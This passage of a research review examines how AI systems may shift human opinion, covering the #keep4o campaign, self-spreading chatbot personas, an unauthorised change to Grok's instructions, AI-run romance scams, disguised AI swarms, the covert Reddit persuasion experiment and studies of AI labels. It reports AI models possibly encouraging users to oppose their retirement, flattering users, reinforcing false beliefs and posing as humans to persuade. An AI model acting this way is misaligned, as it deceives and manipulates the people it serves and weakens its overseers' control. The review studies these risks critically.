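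The researchers scored each statement 1 for yes, −1 for no, and 0 if it was neutral or gave both sides. They measured disagreement as the variance of these scores, which is 1 when a group splits evenly between yes and no, and 0 when everyone gives the same answer. They also calculated how closely each position's score matched its neighbours' average score.

| Participants | Final disagreement | Correlation with neighbours |
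|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| AI only (Grok 4 Fast) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Half humans, half AI | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The mixed network ended with the least disagreement, and statements denying the link between red meat and disease had disappeared. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that AI may help people reach consensus, perhaps by writing statements that combine both sides.

However, they ran the human and mixed networks only once each. They ran the AI-only network 21 times, and the uncertainty they report for its average implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 across runs. If the other networks vary as much, the 0.25 gap between them could easily be chance.

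The participants were also strangers guessing what a group would accept, so their statements weren't necessarily their own beliefs. Even the AI agents agreed less when the researchers asked for their own opinions, with disagreement ending at 0.57 instead of 0.36 in a separate set of 21 runs. With more runs and more questions, the same method could show whether mixed groups tend to settle on whatever answer the AI prefers, which would be a greater concern than how quickly they agree.

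### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Outside the laboratory, some users have publicly campaigned to keep a chatbot. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which many people found warmer. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, despite even more protest posts than the first time.

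In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user mourned a persona called Rui, whom they believed could not exist on any other model.

A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, about ten posts per account, and received 58 million views in total. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies. An AI model sorted the posts into categories, and checks on its accuracy were still incomplete.

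These posts show that some users were attached to GPT-4o and campaigned for it. There is also good evidence that complaints affected OpenAI's decision to bring the model back. OpenAI (2026) explained that it did so after some paying users said they needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

It is much less clear whether GPT-4o encouraged the campaign. *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces a post by an OpenAI employee known as roon, who had received private messages asking for the model's return. Roon wrote that many of them were "clearly written by 4o". This was one person's impression, and people who regularly use a chatbot to write would probably use it to write a complaint too. Researchers would need to see the conversations to find out whether the users or GPT-4o first suggested complaining.

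*Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)* cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally attuned can lead users to oppose its retirement. Users who expect to miss a companion have a reason to protest even if the model never prompts them to. The way OpenAI removed the model may also have made people angrier. Only 31 posts in Lai's sample described the change as forced or imposed, but 52% of them also made demands about rights, compared with about 15% of the rest.

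Neither analysis shows whether the campaigners won over friends who didn't use GPT-4o. They may not have needed to, since their main target was the company. When OpenAI announced the final retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. A chatbot with a small but devoted following could therefore affect a company's decisions without changing public opinion much.

### Users who post for their chatbots

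*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes people, mainly on Reddit, who had turned their accounts over to AI personas. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts. Typically, a user came to believe they had "awakened" a personality in ChatGPT, usually in GPT-4o, and then posted its manifestos about consciousness, AI rights and a mystical idea called the Spiral. In some cases, the AI eventually wrote almost everything posted under the user's name.

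Some users also shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in another person's chatbot. Others made "spores", collections of text describing a particular persona so that they or someone else could recreate it, if necessary on a different company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after the release of GPT-5, and they produced the right sort of persona about half the time.

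A user who repeats a chatbot's argument to a friend has to remember it and answer objections, and will probably do this less well than the chatbot did. Sharing a seed instead gives the friend a chatbot that can keep trying to persuade them for hours, but only if the friend is curious enough to try it. Lopez found that general forums quickly shut these posts down, and that users then often set up their own forums, where most readers were presumably already interested.

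Anyone can read the posts, prompts and forums, but we can only infer what caused them. Lopez called many of the personas parasitic because they seemed to reinforce users' false beliefs while getting those users to spread them. Lopez also seriously considered that the personas might be more like friends, or that some might be deliberately hostile, and admitted that it was still unclear what was going on.

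Because Lopez went looking for these accounts, we can't use their number to estimate how common they are among ChatGPT users. The apparent risk factors included heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how much more common these were in the cases Lopez found than among other users. Lopez was surprised to find that romantic or sexual role-play didn't seem to matter, which gives some reason to doubt that intimacy was the main cause.

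One commenter objected that the users' behaviour can be explained without any parasite. Someone who believes a chatbot is a suffering mind would want to help it, and would post its messages for the same reason believers spread a religion. Lopez replied that a persona can harm people who have good motives, and that the AI had also given many of these users an inflated sense of their own importance.

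The timing is weak evidence that the model itself made a difference. Cases increased sharply around the beginning of April 2025, soon after an update to GPT-4o, and declined in August, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, though a craze can also fade by itself. If the update did start these cases, it started them in many separate relationships at about the same time, without users having to persuade each other.

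### One update, millions of relationships

A person can keep up only a few close relationships. In the Facebook voting experiment, the average user had about ten close friends, even by a fairly generous definition. An AI company can provide close contacts for millions of people, and it can change what all of them hear by editing one set of instructions.

Human friends give bad advice too, but their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose a million people each consult a different friend, and each friend's view is typically wrong by 10 points on a 100-point scale, in a random direction. The typical error in the average of all this advice is 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 points. If everyone consults the same AI system and it is wrong by 10 points, the average is also wrong by 10 points. Real friends are less independent than this, since they follow the same news, but one employee can't change all their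 views overnight by editing a file, as could happen with a shared AI system.

Grok's unprompted talk of "white genocide" in May 2025 seems to have begun with such an edit. According to an xAI explanation quoted by Gizmodo, someone made an unauthorised change to the instructions for Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic.

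The company reversed the change and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), said someone had bypassed its review process for such edits. xAI had also blamed its staff in February for an instruction telling Grok to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Star (2025). In July, after further changes, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

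The May episode shows how quickly a company, or one of its employees, can change what a chatbot tells everyone. There is no evidence that it changed anyone's opinion. The affected bot replied in public, where users could compare its answers, and the message was so out of place that people noticed within a day. A subtler change in private conversations would be harder to spot, because each user sees only their own. The experiment with stealth persuasion suggests that such a change might have little effect, at least on political opinions.

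OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o are closer to what could happen with a companion because they affected private conversations. In April 2025 an update made the model excessively flattering. Fortune quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, calling its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" and announcing that OpenAI had rolled the update back. Human friends might become flatterers too, but they wouldn't all do so at the same time.

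Wu recounts that in September 2025 OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT might switch models mid-conversation when the topic became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. The company presented this as part of its work on safety, and it may well have protected some people. It also means the company decides which model replies when users are most likely to confide in ChatGPT.

Knox and colleagues list "reduced human social influence" among the possible harms of AI companions. They hypothesize that less of the influence on people would come from other humans and more from AI, including indirectly through friends. They don't estimate the size of this shift.

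### How far could the average opinion move?

A simple model gives a rough idea. It is a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard way of describing how people influence one another while holding on to some of their original opinions. People revise their views repeatedly, and each new view is a weighted average of three things:

- their own original view, with weight *L*
- the AI's position, with weight *a* for users and zero for everyone else
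- the current average view of the population, with whatever weight remains

The last of these assumes uniform mixing, which means that everyone pays equal attention to everyone else. Let *f* be the share of people who use the AI, *s* the average original view, *A* the AI's position and *x* the average view once opinions have settled. Then

*x* = *Ls* + *faA* + (1 − *L* − *fa*)*x*

Solving for *x* gives *x* = (*Ls* + *faA*)/(*L* + *fa*). So the average view has moved *fa*/(*L* + *fa*) of the way from where it began to the AI's position.

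If *L* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.02, people give their original view 20% of the weight and users give the AI 2%. The average view then moves 9% (0.02/0.22) of the way to the AI's position if everyone is a user, and 0.5% (0.001/0.201) if 5% are. If the average starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the AI always argues for 100, these shifts are 4.5 points and 0.25 points.

These values are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on how firmly people hold their original views.

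| Share of people who use the AI | *L* = 0.05 | *L* = 0.2 | *L* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 28.6% | 9.1% | 3.8% |

The value of *a*, unlike that of *L*, can be compared with an experiment. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion about universal basic income shifted attitudes by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. If the assistant's position was about 2.5 points from the average user's, that is 2% of the distance, which matches *a* = 0.02. But the estimated shift was only just distinguishable from zero, and the 2.5-point distance is a guess.

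In this model, most of the shift in opinion comes from people influencing one another. If everyone used the AI but ignored other people, giving the AI's position 2% of the weight and their own original view the rest, the average opinion would move 2% of the way to the AI's position. It moves 9% because people also respond to changes in one another's views, which leads to further changes. When only 5% of people are users, about three-quarters of the total shift occurs among the other 95%. Each non-user moves only 0.4% of the way to the AI's position, compared with 2.4% for each user, but there are many more non-users.

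With *L* = 0.2, about nine-tenths of the shift happens in the first ten rounds of revision, which could mean ten months if people reconsider their views monthly. If the company then drops the message and the AI stops influencing views on the issue, the average returns to its starting point at about the same speed. A bad update that lasts a day would therefore do very little, but a steady bias could have its full effect if nobody notices it.

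Uniform mixing is unrealistic, since users of an AI companion may mostly know other users. In the extreme case, the 5% who use it talk only to one another. They move 9% of the way to the companion's position, and nobody else moves. The population average moves 0.45% of the way, almost the same as with uniform mixing, so a national survey would show nearly the same result in both cases. But now all the change is in a small group whose views have moved away from everyone else's.

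### If people need several sources, or the AIs disagree

In the averaging model, every contact has some effect, however small. The number of users matters much more if people need to hear something from several others before they accept it. Suppose everyone has ten random contacts, the AI persuades one user in ten, and anyone it doesn't persuade directly needs at least two persuaded contacts to be convinced. If 5% of people use the AI, only about 0.1% have that many persuaded contacts, compared with 26% if everyone uses it. Going from 5% to universal use makes this kind of spread about 240 times as common, whereas it makes the shift in the averaging model about 18 times as large.

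One companion can't provide reinforcement by itself, but a company with many users can provide it through their friends, so a companion need not be the isolated source described earlier. Someone might hear a claim from their companion in the morning, from a colleague at lunch and from their sister in the evening, without knowing that the colleague and sister got it from the same model.

Competition between AI systems would weaken the effect. Suppose everyone uses one of two systems, whose positions are equally far from the original average but on opposite sides. If each has half of the users, their effects on the average cancel out. If one has 60% of users and the other 40%, the average moves towards the larger system's position by a fifth of 9%, or 1.8%. Competition offers less protection when rival systems make the same mistakes, which is quite possible because companies train them on much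 of the same text.

Even when the average doesn't change, the two groups of users end up on opposite sides of it, each having moved 2% of the way to its own system's position.

If companions simply agree with their users, the 2% of weight that would have gone to the AI's position goes to each user's original view instead. This is the same as raising *L* from 0.2 to 0.22 for everyone who has a companion. If everyone has one, the average view doesn't change, but differences between people end up about 10% larger than they would have been without AI.

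## AI agents that pose as human friends, partners and peers

People who use a companion app know they are talking to software and can take that into account when it gives an opinion, but someone who mistakes an AI agent for a human friend can't. An operator who disguises AI agents as people can also surround someone with several friends who seem to have reached the same view independently, which is impossible with companions that are openly AI. Most of what researchers know about deception by a single fake friend comes from fraud cases.

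### A week with a false friend

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks or months befriending or courting someone by text, then talk them into putting money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders about these operations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 had done the low-level work, and most of them were trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to write the messages.

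In one scam division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% worked on finding targets and winning their trust, and senior staff then took over to extract the money. The share may be different elsewhere in the industry. The conversations are scripted and take place by text, so language models could in principle handle most of them. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam in which AI built the trust entirely by itself, and trafficked workers still cost less than the software.

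Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could do this part of the job. The 22 people who completed the experiment came mostly from a university community and had signed up for a study of how people form relationships online. They texted each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. The researchers told them that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are well behind today's models. The conversations were friendly, not romantic.

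After a week, participants trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust, but the difference in how reliable the partners seemed could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Participants also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. About ten of the 22 participants (46%) installed the AI's app and four (18%) installed the human's. Because everyone received both requests, an exact test counts only the people who installed one app and not the other. The difference is significant at the 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. Some people may also have found the AI's app, a productivity tool, more useful than the human's, a puzzle game.

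The human partners were university employees who did the chatting as part of their ordinary jobs, with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and far more desperate reasons to succeed.

A comparison with a stranger would have been even more useful. Some people will install a free app for anyone who asks politely, and the experiment didn't measure how many would have done so on the first day. It therefore can't show that a week of friendship made either partner more persuasive.

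Installing an app also doesn't mean that someone has changed their mind. It takes a minute and doesn't conflict with anything they believe, so they might do it as a favour or to avoid an awkward refusal. The petition experiments also suggested that opinions and actions can change separately. Fraud victims do come to hold false beliefs, above all that their friend exists and that their investment is growing. But in this experiment the researchers themselves led participants to believe that both partners were human, and nobody tried to convince them of anything like the false belief about the investment.

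A few participants wondered whether they were talking to an AI, and at least one asked, but nearly all of those who had doubts decided that their partner was human. One said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Yet once participants knew that one of their partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also be much easier to pick out the AI from two partners than to suspect, unprompted, that a friend is an AI. If so, there were signs throughout the week that participants had no reason to look for.

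Software has the same difficulty. The researchers generated 250 conversations imitating the friendly stages of a scam and ran them through three widely used moderation tools, none of which correctly identified any of them. One of the tools caught 98% of simulated tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency, whereas a false friendship reads much like a real one until someone mentions money.

### Fraud outside the laboratory

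Later reports show AI being used in real scams. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a scam centre in Myanmar. Using software built with American AI models, he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each target fall in love. Records he smuggled out show some 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in a single month, or more than 1,600 a day, so most of them can have received very little of Ella's attention. In his case, AI seems to have helped more with searching for susceptible people than with deepening any one relationship.

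OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, very probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men with advertisements for a fake dating agency. A chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist, then human staff, who also used AI to write and translate, pressed the men for money. OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but this estimate relies on the scammers' own messages, which it couldn't verify. It also thinks targeted advertising was a key reason people responded. Like political campaigns, the scammers had to pay to get people's attention before they could start a conversation.

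In July the company published *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a report on another Cambodian network that it had begun investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Besides romance scams, the group ran investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that seems closer to full automation, in which a group based in China built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with AI personas. According to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, more than 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. That is no more than about 94 messages per person, or seven a day. Some users no doubt exchanged far more and others gave up at once, but the average suggests flirtation more than a close relationship.

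KSL also reports FBI figures showing that Americans lost nearly $1 billion to romance scams last year, up 38% from the year before, and that people over 60 lost more than half of it. These figures cover all romance scams, and nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI. The AI companies can see only the misuse of their own models, and Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable rather than typical.

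### False friends with political aims

The same OpenAI report from February describes an attempt to approach people with political influence. According to Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), accounts that probably originated in China drafted emails in a consulting company's name, inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. Such approaches long predate AI, which was used here mainly to produce fluent English. An invitation is only the first step towards a relationship, and the drafts don't show that anyone accepted.

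OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as people living in the United States and as Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who was posting criticism of the country. OpenAI thought the tactic was new. The influencer already held these views, so the accounts only had to make posting feel worthwhile, much as an agreeable companion might.

The choice of target fits Katz and Lazarsfeld's two-step flow. A few accounts that befriend an opinion leader can reach that person's whole audience, who already trust the leader and never meet a fake account themselves. But nobody has measured whether the influencer posted more, or whether any followers changed their views.

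### Manufactured agreement

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that the same thing could happen on a much larger scale. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Their main worry is "synthetic consensus", in which many accounts that look independent make a view seem widely held.

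Complex contagion requires reinforcement from several sources, which a lone companion can't provide. A swarm can pretend to be those sources.

It could also do without wide bridges between groups. In the ring of people described earlier, suppose two fake accounts befriend person 10, who then adopts a behaviour with a threshold of two. If one of the accounts also befriends person 11, that person has two contacts who have adopted the behaviour, the fake account and person 10. From there the behaviour spreads by itself, so three fake friendships replace the three real ties between distant groups that it would otherwise need.

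Schroeder and colleagues present much of this as a forecast, with harms that depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. AI-generated propaganda already exists, but the coordinated, largely autonomous swarm they describe is mostly a projection from what separate systems can do. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to African countries, distinguishes true swarms from groups of fake personas that people still direct. The campaign around the influencer looks more like the latter, since its operators were using ChatGPT to polish their work reports.

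Russia's Internet Research Agency ran the best-known earlier campaign in 2016, using fake accounts on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that the cost and slowness of human labour held the operation back, and that AI removes these limits. That is plausible for writing posts, but a campaign also needs people to read them. In the operations OpenAI investigated, some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the popularity of the account seemed to matter most.

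Chatbots could become another source of false claims. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI developers will collect the text as training data. Someone who doubts what several online friends are saying might ask an AI companion and get the same claim back, because whoever runs the friends' accounts also planted it in the companion's training data.

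### Several AI agents against one person

A few experiments have tested whether a group of AI agents persuades people better than one. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, randomly assigned 93 people to discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same whether one agent made them all or several took turns. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other, and all participants knew the agents were AI.

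People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved towards the agents' position by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. Those who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away from its position. The difference of about 0.7 SD is large but imprecise, because each group had only about 30 people. Participants also reported more pressure to agree when there were several agents.

Unlike the earlier experiments on complex contagion, this one kept the number of reminders the same and changed only the number of speakers. The result is still fragile, because the number of agents made a clear difference on only one of the two topics. Part of the gap arose because the lone agent drove people away, which is unusual for a persuasive chatbot. Song and colleagues measured opinions straight after the discussion, so the effect may not have lasted.

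Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more participants rejected the arguments when they faced five. But when the agents agreed with someone, five strengthened that person's opinion more than three did. A group of agents posing as friends may therefore be better at strengthening opinions than at reversing them, which was the aim of the accounts around the influencer.

Agreement among AI agents seems to sway people more on facts than on values. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in group chats with three AI agents. Some participants faced opposition from all three agents throughout, some from only one, and some from one agent at first, with the other two joining it one after the other. On questions of fact, unanimous opposition changed people's answers fastest and furthest, while the changes on questions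 of value were smaller and less consistent. This fits Centola and Macy's point that several sources make a claim more credible, although three opponents also supply more opposing arguments than one.

Some participants resisted because they thought the agents were working together. They became suspicious when messages were repetitive or scripted, or when an agent changed sides without explaining why. Others grew more confident as the agents came to agree one by one, as if each change of position were new evidence.

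### Why a little suspicion matters

Extending the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule shows how much it matters whether people suspect coordination. In that calculation, someone thought a rumour had a 10% chance of being true, and each acquaintance who repeated it tripled the odds. Suppose that each honest acquaintance has a 60% chance of mentioning the rumour if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, and that the person sees a 5% chance that all these acquaintances are accounts run by one operator, who would spread the rumour whether or not it was true.

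| Acquaintances, all of whom repeat the rumour | Belief with no suspicion | Belief with 5% suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 33% |
| 4 | 90% | 27% |
| 5 | 96% | 21% |

If a person has no suspicion, each additional acquaintance who repeats the rumour makes it more believable. If the person is slightly suspicious, the third acquaintance adds nothing, and hearing it from five is less convincing than hearing it from one. Honest acquaintances rarely all mention the same rumour, so when five of them do, a single operator becomes the more likely explanation. Disguise therefore matters more for a false group than for a single false friend, since slight suspicion makes the single friend's claim only three points less believable here.

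The pattern resembles what Song and colleagues found with three and five agents, but their participants knew the agents were AI and may have had other reasons to dislike being outnumbered. Real people also don't calculate like this, and some go along with a group just to fit in.

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch found that people gave plainly wrong answers about the length of a line to match a unanimous group. Robots don't reliably have this effect. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes three versions of Asch's experiment with robots: one found no significant conformity, another found it, and in a third children conformed while adults tended to resist. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the pressure to conform can grow when robots look or behave more like people. Agents that pass as human might therefore exert more pressure than the openly artificial ones in these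 studies, though none of the studies tested that.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, in pairs that changed at random. People were left to guess which partners were human. After each description, everyone saw their partner's and how closely it matched their own. People were at first reluctant to copy partners they thought were AI, but became more willing as the agents' descriptions came closer to those of the rest of the group.

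When AI agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary, but the group agreed less than an all-human one. When they made up three-quarters, agreement recovered and people largely adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. The agents were not instructed to work together. They ran on the same model, so they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. A minority of AI agents can thus have a disproportionate influence on a group without coordinating. But descriptions of an abstract shape are neither true nor false, and the task encouraged people to match their partners, so this is evidence about shared language, not belief.

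### The same exposure from one account or four

A campaign with many accounts usually also sends more messages and reaches more people, so its success wouldn't show that the number of accounts mattered. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, held exposure constant. They simulated a small social network in which 12 AI agents with assigned personalities and opinions posted about platform policies, such as whether to label AI-generated content. In every round after the first, each agent saw one hostile post and four ordinary ones. The hostile posts all came either from one account or from four accounts in rotation.

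Four accounts did not reliably move opinions further than one account did. Among four families of small models, they moved opinions 0.06 points further on a scale from −3 to 3, with a 95% range from −0.01 to 0.13. Among three larger models, they moved opinions 0.04 points less than one account did, a difference that could also be due to chance.

This is a useful warning against assuming that coordination is persuasive in itself, but it is not evidence about people, because the audience were all AI agents. People give in to a group partly because they fear losing friends or want to belong, and the agents had neither motive. The setup was also a weak imitation of peer pressure, since an agent never saw two hostile accounts make the same point in one round. Usman and Williamson note that real campaigns can gain by reaching more people, varying their arguments and exploiting human social identity,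 all of which their design excluded or limited.

The only remaining evidence on human audiences comes from 93 people who talked to openly artificial agents. It suggests that three agents can be more persuasive than one making the same arguments, at least on some topics. Nobody has yet made this comparison with people who thought the agents were human.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

In the largest test of disguised AI agents on an ordinary forum, each agent acted alone. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit with nearly four million members. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view at all, they award it a "delta".

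*Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's extended abstract (2025), describes three kinds of AI comment. Generic comments used only the user's post. For personalised comments, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas, so that it would write like a successful member of the forum. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of the three.

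| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% |
| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI, trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The human figure includes many casual remarks, so it is easy to beat. The forum's regular users are a fairer comparison, and the personalised AI did better than about 99% of them.

The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest had since been deleted. Leaving those out would exaggerate the AI's success if they were posts where it had failed. Even if no comment on a deleted post had earned a delta, the rates for personalised and generic comments would be about 8%, still well above the human figure. But the researchers randomised only the kind of AI comment, not whether a human or an AI replied, so the comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison between the three kinds of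 AI comment.

Personal information made almost no difference, as in the British experiments on political persuasion. The model trained to sound like a member of the forum did worst, so blending in does not explain why the others were effective. A better explanation may be that the system wrote 16 drafts for every post and an AI judge picked the best, a method that also worked well in the British experiments.

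Users never publicly voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments, according to the abstract. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that the accounts had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These are the sort of claims that would make readers trust a stranger's view on a sensitive subject. The experiment can't show how much these false identities helped persuade readers, because it didn't randomise them and had no openly AI accounts for comparison.

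The results are also weak evidence about friendship, because the users had no relationship with the accounts and had come to the forum asking for someone to change their mind. A delta records what a person was willing to say in public at the time, and the team didn't check whether the change lasted.

When the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment, the main objection was that nobody had consented. The users had come to argue with other people, and some had replied to invented stories with their own. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) covered the dispute as it began. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal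 demands.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in advance. A spokeswoman told the Washington Post that the project consisted of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, only one of which involved online forums (Ho (2025)). The committee warned that the forum study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice wasn't binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*. The university gave the principal investigator a warning and promised stricter reviews, including consulting online communities before experimenting on them.

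The researchers argued that their findings would help people understand and resist manipulation by AI, and said that one of them had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. The argument about the findings' usefulness has some merit, because anyone planning a real campaign could run the same test without telling the public what they learned. According to The Decoder, the moderators replied that publishing the results would encourage more such experiments. The team decided not to publish.

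Researchers can deceive participants and still get some consent from them. Gressel and colleagues also hid an AI agent behind a human identity, but their participants had agreed to be in a study, could leave at any time, and learned the truth as soon as it ended, when they could have their data deleted. Researchers could test a group of false peers in the same way, by inviting volunteers to a forum built for the purpose and randomising whether one account or several made the same argument to them.

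## Safeguards: labels, design limits, audits and law

An AI friend can change someone's mind only if the person trusts it (perhaps because they think it is human), the subject comes up, and its argument convinces them. Most safeguards interfere with only one of these steps. A measure that works against AIs that pose as human may therefore do nothing about a companion whose user has always known it is software.

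### What an AI label changes

The simplest safeguard is a notice that a chatbot is an AI. To test such notices, researchers have all participants talk to the same model and vary only what they believe about it.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments of this kind on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some people believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought its position was fixed, so they may have seen little point in arguing.

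*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no such difference when more was at stake. Each of the 955 participants named a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported claim that they believed, and GPT-4o argued against it. Some had read that they would talk to an AI, and others that they would talk to an "expert". Their confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other claims, whichever description they had read. About a fifth of the "expert" group suspected an AI, but leaving them out didn't change the result.

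A third study got the opposite result from Tomaino's. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theories fell by 7 points among people who knew it was an AI and by about 13 among those who thought it was human. But the researchers left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of that group, and doubters may well be harder to persuade. If they changed no more than the people who knew they faced an AI, the gap between the groups would shrink from 6 points to 4. If they didn't change at all, it would shrink to less than 2.

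Studies of politics mostly find that AI labels make no difference to persuasion. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that in the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that posed as a human and one that identified itself as an AI were equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans written arguments about little-discussed policies and also found no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a prominent label during live conversations with 1,500 British adults about policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive.

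| Study | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Everyday opinions | More persuasion when people thought it was an AI |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other weak claims | No clear difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | 7 points as an AI, about 13 as a human |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration | No difference |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Written policy arguments | About 10 points on average, with no clear difference between labels |
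| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | British policies | 13.1 points with an AI label, 12.6 without |

Earlier research on labels was more encouraging. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) lists several studies in which people were more sceptical of messages labelled as AI-written. But many of these studies asked people to rate a message or its source, and a message can change people's minds even if they rate it poorly. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which AI and human sources were equally able to change attitudes.

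Labels do reduce belief in what AI-generated images imply, by 0.21 and 0.25 SD in two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. Origin matters a great deal for a photograph, which is evidence only if a camera took it, but an argument about rent control can be equally good whoever makes it.

The label in the British experiment also gave people almost no new information. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly everyone who opens a companion app on purpose must also know they are talking to one.

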